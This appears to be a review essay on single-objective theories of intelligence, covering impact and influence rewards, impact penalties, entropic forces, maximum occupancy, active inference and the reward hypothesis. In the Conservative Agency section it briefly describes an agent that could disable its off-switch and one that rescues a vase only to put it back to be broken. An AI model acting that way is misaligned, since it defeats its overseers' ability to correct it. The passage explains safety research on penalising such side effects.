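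RIDE had a smaller advantage in environments that stay the same from one episode to the next. On the first level of a Mario game, even the standard learner did about as well as RIDE. In VizDoom, a three-dimensional shooting game, RIDE only matched the prediction-error method.

The formula rewards change in the representation whether or not the agent caused it. An agent standing still on a moving walkway would presumably collect reward, because its own steps can change its position and the representation therefore has to include it. The formula also treats damage and improvement alike. Raileanu and Rocktäschel list distinguishing desirable from undesirable impact and accounting for longer-term effects as future work.

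A robotics thesis, *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025), applies the same idea to robots that explore indoor spaces. It replaces the visit counts with estimates, because exact counts would treat nearly identical views as different states. Impact here is the difference between two consecutive observations, so a robot can score well by driving into a new room without changing anything in it.

### Rewarding influence on other agents

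Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, counted changes in what other agents do. Their reward for agent k is

cₖ = Σⱼ D[ p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) ‖ p(aⱼ | sⱼ) ]

The sum runs over the other agents j. p(aⱼ | aₖ, sⱼ) gives the probabilities of j's possible actions given what k has just done. The baseline, p(aⱼ | sⱼ), averages those probabilities over everything k might have done. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

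Suppose k moves half the time, and j turns left nine times in ten when k moves and one time in ten when k stands still. On average j turns left half the time, so each of k's actions shifts the odds from 50:50 to 90:10 or 10:90, for a reward of 0.53 bits. If k always moves, it gets no reward, however j behaves. Averaged over many steps, the reward equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, so it is close to effective empowerment, with another agent in place of the lamps.

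Jaques and colleagues tested the influence reward in Cleanup and Harvest, two games in which agents collect apples. An agent can gain in the short term by acting selfishly, but the group collects more when everyone cooperates. In both games, agents rewarded for influence as well as apples eventually collected more as a group than agents rewarded for apples alone. They also did better than comparison agents that could see one another's actions but received no reward for influence.

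In one high-scoring Cleanup run, the agent with the influence reward moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement became a signal to a neighbour that could not see the apple.

In another experiment, the agents could send each other symbols. In Cleanup the best results came from training the messages on influence alone, with no reward for apples. Agents whose actions depended more on messages tended to earn more, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. Jaques and colleagues argue that a listener trained only on apples will ignore messages that don't help it, so a sender has to be useful to gain influence. Physical influence doesn't require being useful, since an agent can change another's behaviour by blocking its path. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence need not be cooperative, and that repeated meetings between the same agents may have discouraged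 false messages.

Several later methods build usefulness into the reward:

- *PIMAEX* (2025) includes a term that multiplies an agent's influence on another by the other agent's reward.
- *MAGIC* (2026) uses a learned model to compare teammates' futures after the agent's real action and after a substitute, then filters the difference according to whether the team benefits.
- *CARGO* (2026), a method for cooperative driving, combines an agent's influence on another's next action with the value of that action to the team.

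These additions suggest that influence alone was too broad an incentive, even for teamwork. *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) narrows the incentive differently, by concentrating several agents' influence on key parts of the environment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) returns to capacity, with each agent maximising control over its own future and treating the others as interference.

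### Penalising impact

With a minus sign in front, a measure of impact can help to prevent damage. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, were concerned with machines whose designers have specified the wrong reward and will want to correct it later. Their method, attainable utility preservation, subtracts a penalty from the task reward R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

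The sums run over a set of auxiliary goals that the agent is not pursuing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most future reward it could collect for goal i if it took action a now, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. An action has a large impact if it greatly changes what the agent could achieve.

Suppose the box has eight auxiliary goals, each worth 1 point per step while the lamps show one particular pattern, and each step of delay reduces a point's value by 10%. If at least one lamp is lit at the start, switching to another pattern gives a fraction of about 0.03, because the agent can easily switch back. Smashing the box gives about 0.88. The measure depends only on what the agent can no longer do, regardless of how many parts broke.

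Turner and colleagues show how the choice of baseline can produce strange behaviour. An agent that compares the world with its starting state may interfere with changes that were already under way. An agent that compares the world with one in which it never acted may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put the vase back to be broken. They therefore compare acting with doing nothing at each step. They penalise gains in ability as well as losses, since an agent could otherwise disable its off-switch without penalty.

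They tested these choices in five small grid worlds, each with a particular side effect the agent could cause, such as irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The full method, which also looked several steps ahead for delayed effects, achieved the best outcome in all five. Every version with a different baseline, no penalty for gains or no look-ahead failed at least one. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five could be enough. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends the method by allowing other scoring functions in place of Q and adjusting λ during operation to limit the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes.

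### Destruction, maintenance and the long run

Raileanu and Rocktäschel proposed their reward as an aid to exploration, and Jaques and colleagues proposed theirs as an aid to coordination. Neither is a theory of intelligence. Anyone who wanted to base such a theory on impact would have to deal with the fact that destruction is often the easiest way to have an impact. For example, a person can crush a watch in a second without the years of training needed to build one.

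Much skilled behaviour also prevents change. A pilot who holds a steady altitude in rough air has almost no impact on the altitude if impact is measured against the previous moment. Measuring against what would have happened otherwise gives the pilot due credit, but the size of the difference doesn't show whether an action was helpful or harmful. Someone who props up a wall that was about to fall makes the same size of difference as someone who knocks down a wall that would have stood.

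A defender can reply that these examples look only one step ahead. Smashing the box changes 40 parts once, whereas moving all the switches changes 6 at every step, which adds up to more by the seventh. An agent that is to make many changes over a long life has to preserve its ability to make them, so over a long horizon impact begins to favour the same states as empowerment. This gives the agent a reason not to smash the box at the start, but flipping three switches for ever shows little intelligence. And if the agent knows when the episode will end, its best plan is to flip the switches until the last step and then smash the box.

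Maximising capacity can lead to an equally trivial result. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) describe a machine with an alarm that may ring one day. At startup, an agent can either find out whether the alarm will ever ring, which permanently turns off a display, or keep the display responsive to its buttons. They prove that an agent maximising its long-run empowerment always keeps the display.

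The defender can also ask for a representation in which pointless changes count for little. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards an agent for reaching states that it has visited before but that are far away in time. This reward favours actions that lead to widely spread futures, so it should discourage smashing the box, after which every moment would be the same.

But the better the representation separates important changes from pointless ones, the less impact itself explains. Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, made the same separation for empowerment. In Crafter, a survival game, they counted only the items the agent was carrying. They left out health, hunger and thirst because control over these would include, for example, a skill for lowering its own health. That was sensible, but it relied on the designers' view of what is good for the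 agent. In an animal, hunger, thirst and pain could distinguish the important changes instead, which is much of the multiple-drive view.

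## Keeping many futures open by maximising entropy

Empowerment counts only the outcomes an agent can control. Several researchers have dropped that condition and proposed that intelligent agents keep as many futures open as they can, whether or not they control which one happens. These researchers measure the variety of futures by entropy (H in the earlier formulas), the average uncertainty about which one will occur. Eight equally likely futures have an entropy of 3 bits, even if coin tosses rather than the agent decide among them.

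### A force towards more possible paths

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, borrowed the idea from physics, where some forces arise from entropy alone. A long molecule in a piece of rubber can crumple in an enormous number of ways but can lie straight in only one. Random thermal motion keeps crumpling it, so anyone who stretches the rubber feels it pull back. The formula for such a force is

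F = T∇S

S is the entropy of each possible arrangement, here each degree of stretch. ∇S points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest and is larger where the rise is steeper. T is the temperature, which sets the strength of the pull.

Wissner-Gross and Freer replaced the entropy of present arrangements with the entropy of future paths:

F(X₀, τ) = T_c ∇S_c(X, τ), evaluated at X = X₀

X₀ is the system's present state and τ is the horizon. S_c is the entropy of the paths the system might take from a given state over time τ. T_c, the "causal path temperature", is a parameter that sets the strength of the force, not a physical temperature. The system moves towards states with more varied futures. The force is zero if τ is zero, if all positions are equivalent, or if the system and its surroundings contain no randomness, since only one path then leads from each state.

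They applied this force in four simulations. In the first, a particle in a box moved to the centre, where it was farthest from the walls. In the second, a cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it upright, because from there it could most easily swing the pole to any other angle.

The other two simulations copied tests that psychologists give to animals. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc stood for the animal. One small disc lay loose, and another was stuck inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter. The large disc knocked the loose disc into the tube, which freed the one inside, and then pushed the freed disc around. In the cooperation puzzle, two discs in separate compartments lined up and pulled both ends of a string at once, bringing an object within reach.

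The interesting behaviour appeared only when the force was strong enough and the horizon long enough. For the pole, the energy of the forcing had to exceed the energy needed to lift the pole, and τ had to be longer than the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

The large disc increased S_c by freeing the small one because S_c counts the paths of every part of the system, including parts the force doesn't act on. Unlike empowerment, S_c can therefore increase when an agent loses control. A causal entropic agent might well smash the box of switches and lamps from the last section, because the 40 loose pieces could then roll in any direction, even though the agent would lose all control over the lamps.

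### Whether physics supplies such a force

Jostling molecules produce the pull of stretched rubber, so nobody has to add it to the equations of motion. Critics can fairly object that the causal entropic force has no such origin. Wissner-Gross and Freer define it by analogy, apply it to chosen parts of each system and observe the results. Their derivation works out what the definition implies for one class of mechanical systems, but doesn't show that the force acts on any real object. Such a force would be strange, because an object's motion now would depend on paths it may never take.

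Their paper does suggest how living things could follow the formula without any new physics. An agent could use a learned model of its world to generate sample futures, estimate the force from them and act accordingly. The formula is then a decision rule, which an animal might follow or an engineer might program. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) instead treats the principle as a statement about what an observer knows. An observer who is as ignorant as possible about an agent's intentions treats all its available futures as equally likely, and can work back from them to the choice the agent will probably make now. This version can be tested against the movements of real animals, but its entropy describes the observer's ignorance, so it doesn't explain why the animals move.

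Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argued mathematically that the force can be zero. If a system moves in discrete steps and its next state depends only on its present one, the entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that each step adds. When the noise is the same everywhere, each step adds the same amount wherever the system is. Every starting state then has the same path entropy, so ∇S_c is zero. Kappen points out that all four published examples have this kind of noise.

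Wissner-Gross and Freer rely on walls to make some positions better than others. But the collisions in their examples are elastic, and Kappen argues that a path that bounces elastically is the mirror image of one that never met a wall, so it has the same entropy. He allows that unobserved parts of the system might account for the tool-use and cooperation results, but not the particle or pole results. If time is continuous, the path entropy becomes infinite. A finite version has to compare the motion with some reference motion, which the original paper doesn't specify. The simulated discs may therefore have behaved as reported for reasons that the stated formula doesn't capture.

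Tiomkin, Polani and colleagues link this proposal more closely to empowerment in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (2023). They define a generalised empowerment that can measure how much a single action affects the whole path that follows. They describe this measure as a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing, in which the agent ignores any future variation it cannot control.

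### Occupying as many paths as possible

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, make variety the aim of behaviour without proposing a force. Under their maximum occupancy principle, an agent tries to take as varied a course as possible through actions and states over the long run. The value of a state s under a policy π is

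V_π(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( α H(A | sₜ) + β H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

H(A | sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action at step t, and H(S′ | sₜ, aₜ) is the remaining uncertainty about the next state once it has acted. The weights α and β set how much each entropy counts. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so no fixed horizon is needed. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that path entropy of this form is the only smooth measure of occupancy that assigns more value to less likely paths and adds up from one step to the next.

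Food and survival matter even though they don't appear in the formula, because a dead agent can only stay where it is, so its entropy is zero for ever.

Suppose an agent can step into a fatal pit or into a room where it will always have two safe moves. Let α be 1, β be 0 and γ be 0.9. The room offers 1 bit per step, which adds up to 10 bits after discounting (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and the pit offers nothing. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to 2 raised to the power γV, where V is the value in bits of the state it leads to. The agent therefore chooses the room over the pit with odds of 2⁹, or 512, to 1. With γ at 0.5, the odds fall to 2 to 1. The agent always has some chance of stepping into the pit, but that chance is very small if it looks far enough ahead.

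By the same reasoning, reward is a means of staying alive. The agent needs energy from food to keep moving. When it is about to run out, it heads for food because it would otherwise have no more choices to make. It has no reason to collect more once it is well fed.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this in a grid world of four rooms with a small food source in each. Their agent roamed through all four rooms when its energy was high and went straight to food when its energy was low. An agent rewarded for food lingered around one source, even though the researchers had given it enough random moves to match the first agent's lifespan. An agent that always moved at random died before it had visited much of the grid.

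In a cat-and-mouse version, the mouse often teased the cat, led it round an obstacle and then reached the food the cat had been blocking. The mouse ran clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often, whereas a mouse rewarded for staying alive ran clockwise 90% of the time. With a cart and pole, the occupancy agent swung the pole from side to side within the permitted 36 degrees, which the researchers call dancing. Agents that maximised empowerment, or were rewarded for staying alive, held the pole close to upright. A simulated four-legged robot learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward. When the researchers added an energy supply that could run out, the robot walked straight to the food and then wandered.

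The main evidence for the principle is that these agents survived while behaving far less repetitively than the reward-driven ones. The "basic form of altruism" in another simulation is less convincing. An agent controlled a fence that confined a randomly moving pet. It left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and nearly all the time when β was 1. It did so because a roaming pet made the next state harder to predict, not because it took the pet's interests into account. Any other source of randomness behind the fence would have had the same effect.

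### When the world is noisy

The example of the rat with a button and a lamp shows how occupancy differs from empowerment. The table gives the bits each objective assigns to one step if the rat presses the button half the time and α is 1.

| Button | Empowerment | Occupancy, β = 0 | Occupancy, β = 1 | Occupancy, β = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works perfectly | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lamp lights at random | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
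| Disconnected, lamp always dark | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An empowerment maximiser prefers the working button, while an occupancy maximiser with β at 1 prefers the random lamp, because it gets variety from the lamp as well as from its own choices. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues note that a negative β approximates empowerment. The first two rows are consistent with this, and the last row shows why it is only an approximation.

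That row also shows a weakness in counting actions. The disconnected button does nothing, yet the choice of whether to press it is worth a full bit. A designer could increase an agent's score by listing the same movement twice under different names. The researchers leave open how an agent would find out which actions are available to it, and the objective depends heavily on the answer.

The researchers tested whether an agent that maximises entropy gets stuck wherever the world is most random. They made one of the four rooms noisy, so every action there moved the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Agents with a higher β spent more time in the noisy room, but agents with a higher γ spent less, because they could not reliably reach food from inside it. In the cart and pole test, the agent's pushes failed at random in one half of the track. As failures became more common, agents with β at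 0 spent less time in that half. Agents with a positive β spent more time there than agents with β at 0, which lowered their life expectancy in some settings. Whether an occupancy agent seeks or avoids noise therefore depends on β and γ, which the principle doesn't fix.

### Avoiding surprise and the dark room

The free energy principle, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and others, seems to imply the opposite. An organism can live only within a narrow range of conditions. According to the principle, it has a model of the world that gives a high probability to the sensations of a healthy creature of its kind, and it acts to avoid sensations that the model makes improbable. The surprise of an observation o under a model m is −log P(o | m). Free energy is an upper bound on this surprise that is easier for the organism to compute. Perception lowers free energy by improving the organism's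 guess about what is causing its sensations, and action lowers it by bringing about the sensations the organism expects.

Active inference, the theory of action that goes with the principle, gives each plan π an expected free energy:

G(π) = D[ Q(o | π) ‖ P(o) ] + E[ H( P(o | s) ) ]

Q(o | π) is what the agent predicts it will observe if it follows plan π, and P(o) is what it prefers to observe. The first term, risk, is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. The second term, ambiguity, is high when the plan leads to states s that produce unreliable observations, such as being in thick fog. The agent favours plans with a low total.

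The best-known objection is that a creature that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, because nothing would ever happen to surprise it, yet real animals leave such places. Defenders of the principle reply that surprise depends on the creature's model. A rat's model gives slow starvation a very low probability, so an empty stomach surprises the rat even in a monotonous room.

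Suppose a rat's model represents its preference for being fed as P(fed) = 0.99. If the rat stays in the room, it will certainly go hungry. If it goes out, it will be fed four times in five. It can always tell whether it is fed, so ambiguity is zero. The risk is log₂(1/0.01), or 6.6 bits, for staying and 0.6 bits for going out, so the rat goes out. If the model instead sets P(fed) to 0.1, the risk is 0.15 bits for staying and 2.0 bits for going out, so the rat stays in the room and starves.

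The reply therefore answers the objection, but only because somebody has put the right preferences into the model. Under the same formula, one rat goes out to look for food while the other does not and dies.

### Whether the preferences are drives

Kiefer describes these preferences as a model of homeostatic set points, the values at which a body keeps variables such as its temperature, and says they can function like explicit rewards. Built-in preferences for being warm, fed and watered look very like a list of bodily drives. Someone who holds that animals have several innate needs could accept the whole theory and ask where those preferences came from.

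Treating preferences as probabilities puts them on a common scale. If healthy rats are almost never cold but are often a little hungry, cold should score as much more surprising than hunger, and a rat should put up with a good deal of hunger to stay warm. An experimenter could measure how body temperature and blood sugar vary in healthy rats, turn those measurements into preferences and predict what the rats will choose when they cannot have both warmth and food. A theory with separate drives for hunger and cold needs another way to settle that conflict. But this advantage disappears if the theorist adjusts the preferences afterwards to match the rats' choices.

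Active inference's single objective does yield one motive that isn't on the list, something like curiosity. Kiefer shows that if all outcomes are equally acceptable, minimising expected free energy amounts to maximising the information that observations will give about hidden states. An agent without any preferences would therefore still look behind the door. Hunger, thirst and the other motives on the list come from the animal's biology.

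### Entropy under constraints

Kiefer argues that all three theories maximise entropy under a constraint. Empowerment favours varied outcomes as long as the agent can control them. Active inference favours varied states as long as they fit the agent's model, which he brings out by rewriting expected free energy as an energy term minus an entropy:

G(π) = E[ −log P(s, o) ] − H[ Q(s | π) ]

Kiefer believes that maximum occupancy has a hidden constraint, although it seems to have none. In the simulations, death is a state in which nothing ever changes, but real bodies fall apart when they die, which increases disorder. He argues that a true entropy maximiser should therefore find death attractive, unless it already distinguishes itself from its surroundings and counts its own actions separately.

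How much this matters depends on β. If a living agent in a predictable world has two moves, it gets 1 bit of entropy per step. If its decaying body would pass at random into one of eight states at each step, death gives 3 bits. With α and β both at 1, death is therefore worth more than life. With β at 0.3, the value used in one version of the noisy room, death is worth 0.9 bits per step, slightly less than life. With β at 0, the default in most of the simulations, the randomness of decay adds no value.

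Even then, the agent survives only because the designer has given a living agent more actions than a dead one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues provide good evidence for this. When they measured an agent's randomness relative to the number of actions available, so that having more actions no longer earned more reward, the best policy was to move at random whether or not a fatal state lay nearby. This supports Kiefer's main point that the occupancy agent's tendency to survive comes from its list of actions. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, who are proponents of maximum occupancy, accept much of Kiefer's comparison in *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) and agree that a survival mechanism emerges implicitly from how they treat terminal states.

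Kiefer had also complained that earlier comparisons let agents see everything, so the ambiguity term had no effect. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote therefore built a small grid with two food sources whose contents an agent could check only by standing on them. They gave the active inference agent no preference among states except to avoid starvation. It mostly settled beside one source, while the occupancy agent travelled between the two. When the researchers tuned the active inference agent to live about as long and choose about as randomly as the occupancy agent, it changed sources 3.8 times per thousand steps, compared with 13.3 for the occupancy agent. They acknowledge that uncertainty in this grid was concentrated at the food, and that an active inference agent might explore much more widely in a world with more to find out.

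Kiefer is probably right that entropy alone doesn't produce intelligent behaviour, since the random walker in the four rooms behaved with high entropy but still died. But his argument doesn't show which constraints are needed. A single constraint, such as staying alive, would fit the single-objective view. If real animals also need separate constraints for warmth, water, safety and company, then entropy maximisation describes what an animal does when those needs are met, and the constraints explain most of its other behaviour.

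### Intelligence as physical efficiency

*Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (Fagan, 2026) also draws on physics, but to measure intelligence rather than explain motives. It defines intelligence as the amount of goal-directed work an agent brings about per unit of information it irreversibly processes. The physical limits on intelligence come from Landauer's principle, that erasing information requires a minimum amount of energy. Fagan extends this principle to other conserved quantities, such as electric charge and angular momentum.

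The work includes everything the agent sets off, minus what would have happened if it had remained passive. This gives the measure a clear baseline, but it also seems to give a very high score to a thermostat that starts a large boiler by flipping one switch. We cannot tell from the definition alone whether efficient systems also solve unfamiliar problems.

Efficiency measures of this kind also depend on what one counts. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) proves that the number of bits a system learns per joule can be arbitrarily large if the calculation omits orderly resources that enter from outside, such as a supply of blank memory. Fagan's formula uses a mathematical filter to pick out the work that serves the agent's goal, so one has to specify the goal before calculating the agent's intelligence.

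## Reward as the single objective

Theories based on empowerment or entropy give every agent the same goal. Many reinforcement learning researchers instead allow any goal, as long as the agent receives it as a reward signal. In their view, intelligence is whatever makes the agent's total reward large over the long run.

### Performance in every computable world

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines a measure of intelligence that applies to people, dogs, robots and programs alike. Any such measure needs a way to show the agent what counts as success, and most agents don't understand instructions. Animal trainers use treats for this, and Legg and Hutter use a reward signal. In a narrow sense the agent always has the same goal, which is to get more reward. But the environment determines what earns reward, which could be winning a game or solving a puzzle.

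The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, so they don't need to choose a horizon or a discount. An environment is computable if a program could calculate the probability of everything that happens in it. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

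This weighting favours agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58. The measure also favours breadth. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low because it could only play chess. A crude program that records which action has brought the best reward after each observation would score higher, since it can learn something in almost any environment.

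The weights depend on the choice of programming language. Changing the language changes each program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small for reasonable languages. But a difference of only 20 bits would change a weight by a factor of about a million.

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter had defined earlier. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience so far and treats the simpler ones as more probable. It predicts how each possible course of action would turn out across those worlds, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is a theoretical ideal that nobody can build, because no program can calculate K for every environment, and the planning would take far too long even if one could.

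Legg and Hutter use one objective to measure intelligence, which is the first of the five things that "one objective explains intelligence" can mean. An agent with a high score can pursue whatever reward it receives, but we can't use the score to work out what a rat is trying to get. Legg and Hutter aren't sure that people would score well, because much of the human brain is specialised for information from human senses.

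### The squirrel and the kitchen robot

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) makes the larger claim that perception, motor control, planning, memory and social intelligence can all serve the single goal of maximising reward. One example is a squirrel whose only reward is satiation, the absence of hunger. To keep hunger low, it must recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember the places. It must also bluff about those places so that other squirrels don't steal the nuts. A kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness would likewise need to tell clean plates from dirty ones, predict mess from conversation and encourage children to make less of it.

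The reward hypothesis is the claim that a single number can express any goal. It is easily confused with a second claim, that maximising even a simple reward in a rich enough world will produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence. Silver and colleagues separate the two in a footnote and defend the second. They recognise that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for each object it identifies correctly. They claim that the abilities will appear without such specific rewards, and that many different rewards would produce much the same abilities.

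The best example in "Reward is enough" is AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and no reward before the end. Earlier programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems and struggled to combine the solutions. AlphaZero learned all of them together and discovered new openings. The same method worked for chess. This is good evidence that one reward can produce many skills, but only in a world with fixed rules, where the program could play as many games as it needed.

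Part of the claim is close to a truism. If a squirrel needs a good memory to stay fed, then a squirrel that stays as well fed as possible has a good memory. The other part, that an agent can acquire such abilities by trial and error, could be false. Silver and colleagues conjecture that a powerful learner in a complex environment will do so, but they don't guarantee how much experience it would need, which they say depends partly on its built-in biases. They also accept that some knowledge has to be innate. For example, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions.

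Language was already a partial exception in 2021. Silver and colleagues acknowledged that a different single objective, predicting text, had brought significant success, but they doubted that it would be enough for using language with a purpose, as a salesperson does when adapting to each customer.

### When no weighted sum will do

Silver and colleagues wrote in *Reward is enough* that a scalar reward, meaning a single number, can represent "weighted combinations of objectives". In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply that some sensible choices do not maximise any weighted sum of the objectives.

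Suppose a rat must spend the night in one of three places. Food has weight w, between 0 and 1, and water has weight 1 − w.

| Place | Food | Water | Weighted sum | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 10 | 0 | 10w | 0 |
| Stream | 0 | 10 | 10(1 − w) | 0 |
| Garden | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If w is at least a half, the barn scores 5 or more. If w is less than a half, the stream scores more than 5. The garden always scores 4, so the rat never chooses it, whatever the weights, even though neither of the other places beats it on both goals. A rat that needs both food and water to survive should choose the garden, and it will if it maximises the smaller of the two amounts.

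The example is a good objection to weighted sums, but the smaller of two amounts is still a single number. A designer who wants the rat in the garden can give a reward of 4 for a night there and nothing for the other two. The example shows that how several objectives are combined into one number (scalarisation) can matter as much as the weights.

It also matters whether each night counts separately. A rat that tosses a coin between the barn and the stream gets 5 of each on average, which is better than the garden, but this doesn't help an animal that needs both every night. A designer might still want the smaller of the two averages to be as large as possible, perhaps because the rat can store food and water for weeks. The coin toss is then worth 5, while the barn or the stream alone is worth nothing. No scalar reward can reproduce this preference, because the expected reward from a coin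 toss always lies between the rewards for its two outcomes.

Non-linear combinations are also awkward to split into step-by-step rewards. Suppose the rat collects 4 units of food and then 4 units of water. A weighted sum is easy to split, because the designer can reward each item as the rat collects it. But if the objective is the smaller of the two amounts, rewarding the smaller gain at each step gives a total of zero, because the rat gains no water at the first step and no food at the second. The total should be 4, the smaller of the two final amounts.

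*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the general remedy, which is to reward the agent for the change in the value of its whole history. The rat then gets nothing for the food and 4 for the water. If it had drunk first, it would have got the 4 for the food. The reward for the same drink therefore depends on what came before, so in general the agent or its designer would have to remember everything that has happened. For the rat, two running totals would be enough, and in theories of homeostatic reward the body's reserves serve as those totals.

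Vamplew and colleagues make two further arguments. First, some goals have strict priority over others. If no amount of food can justify any risk of poison, no finite penalty for poison is large enough, because a large enough meal or a small enough risk would still make the gamble worthwhile. Second, an agent's needs change. An agent that records food and water rewards separately can learn where the water is while it is looking for food, then go straight there once it is thirsty. An agent that sees only the combined total cannot do this, because it cannot tell which part came from water.

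*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) finds a similar weakness in fixed weights. In its model, an agent chooses between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. If the task has any positive weight, a large enough payoff makes the agent break the rule almost every time, even in situations where people never reward it for doing so. A policy that learns from experience which objective people reward in each situation avoids this problem, as long as its experience comes from people who reward good conduct.

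### What a step-by-step reward can express

We can say that the rat that starved beside its grain maximised reward if we define the reward as one for lying down. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) uses the same construction to point out that the reward hypothesis is trivially true if a goal is just a single policy like the rat's. The interesting results concern goals that allow several policies or rank them.

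*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) shows that some simple tasks cannot be expressed with a Markov reward, the standard kind in reinforcement learning, which depends only on what is happening now. One such task is to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. In another, the agent can press a red or a blue button in each of two rooms, and must press a different one in each. A reward that makes both red-then-blue and blue-then-red optimal must make each button a best choice in each room. It therefore makes red-then-red optimal too, which breaks the task's rule.

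Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small worlds, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no Markov reward. The share of tasks with a Markov reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. The team also gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. But they prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without having one that works in all of them, so a designer may need to know which environment the agent will be in. Doina Precup and Satinder Singh co-wrote both this paper and *Reward is enough*.

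A later paper, *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), adds that no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the equal mix is optimal, so is playing rock every time. Playing only rock would fail against an opponent who noticed the pattern, and Silver and colleagues expect reward maximisers to randomise against such opponents. But the reason to randomise then depends on the opponent's memory. The maximum occupancy agent has no opponent and still prefers to choose evenly between two equally safe moves, and no Markov reward makes that the only optimal policy.

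Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly what the reward hypothesis requires. They represent a goal as a preference between possible histories, including gambles between them, and prove that a Markov reward can express it if and only if the preference meets five conditions:

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
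- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble between A and C to the same gamble between B and C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same experience t before both A and B multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), from 0 to 1, and never reverses it.

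The first four are the classic conditions of von Neumann and Morgenstern, which guarantee that some number can represent the value of each whole history. The fifth allows the agent to build up that number one step at a time:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Here t·h is the history that begins with experience t and continues with h, u is its value, and r(t) is the reward for t alone.

The difficult cases above each break one of these conditions. The designer who cares about the smaller average breaks independence, and strict priority breaks continuity. Pressing a different button in each room breaks the fifth condition, because the better button in the second room depends on what the agent did in the first. The agent can often get around the last failure by remembering more, for example by treating "I pressed red" as part of its present situation, but more memory doesn't help with the other two.

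Completeness, the condition that an agent either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them, may be the most important condition for a theory of motives. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all, which some philosophers think is the case with justice and mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that writing a goal as a reward assumes the agent never faces incomparable or incommensurable options.

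People often break these conditions in experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that their result concerns goals, and that behaviour can fall short of them. That is reasonable for a designer specifying what a machine should do. But someone who claims that people behave as if they maximised a reward can't use this reply, because that claim is about behaviour.

### Does AIXI maximise empowerment?

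In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) try to connect the most general reward maximiser with empowerment, the best-known influence-based objective. If they were right, an ideal reward maximiser would also maximise its potential influence, whatever its reward.

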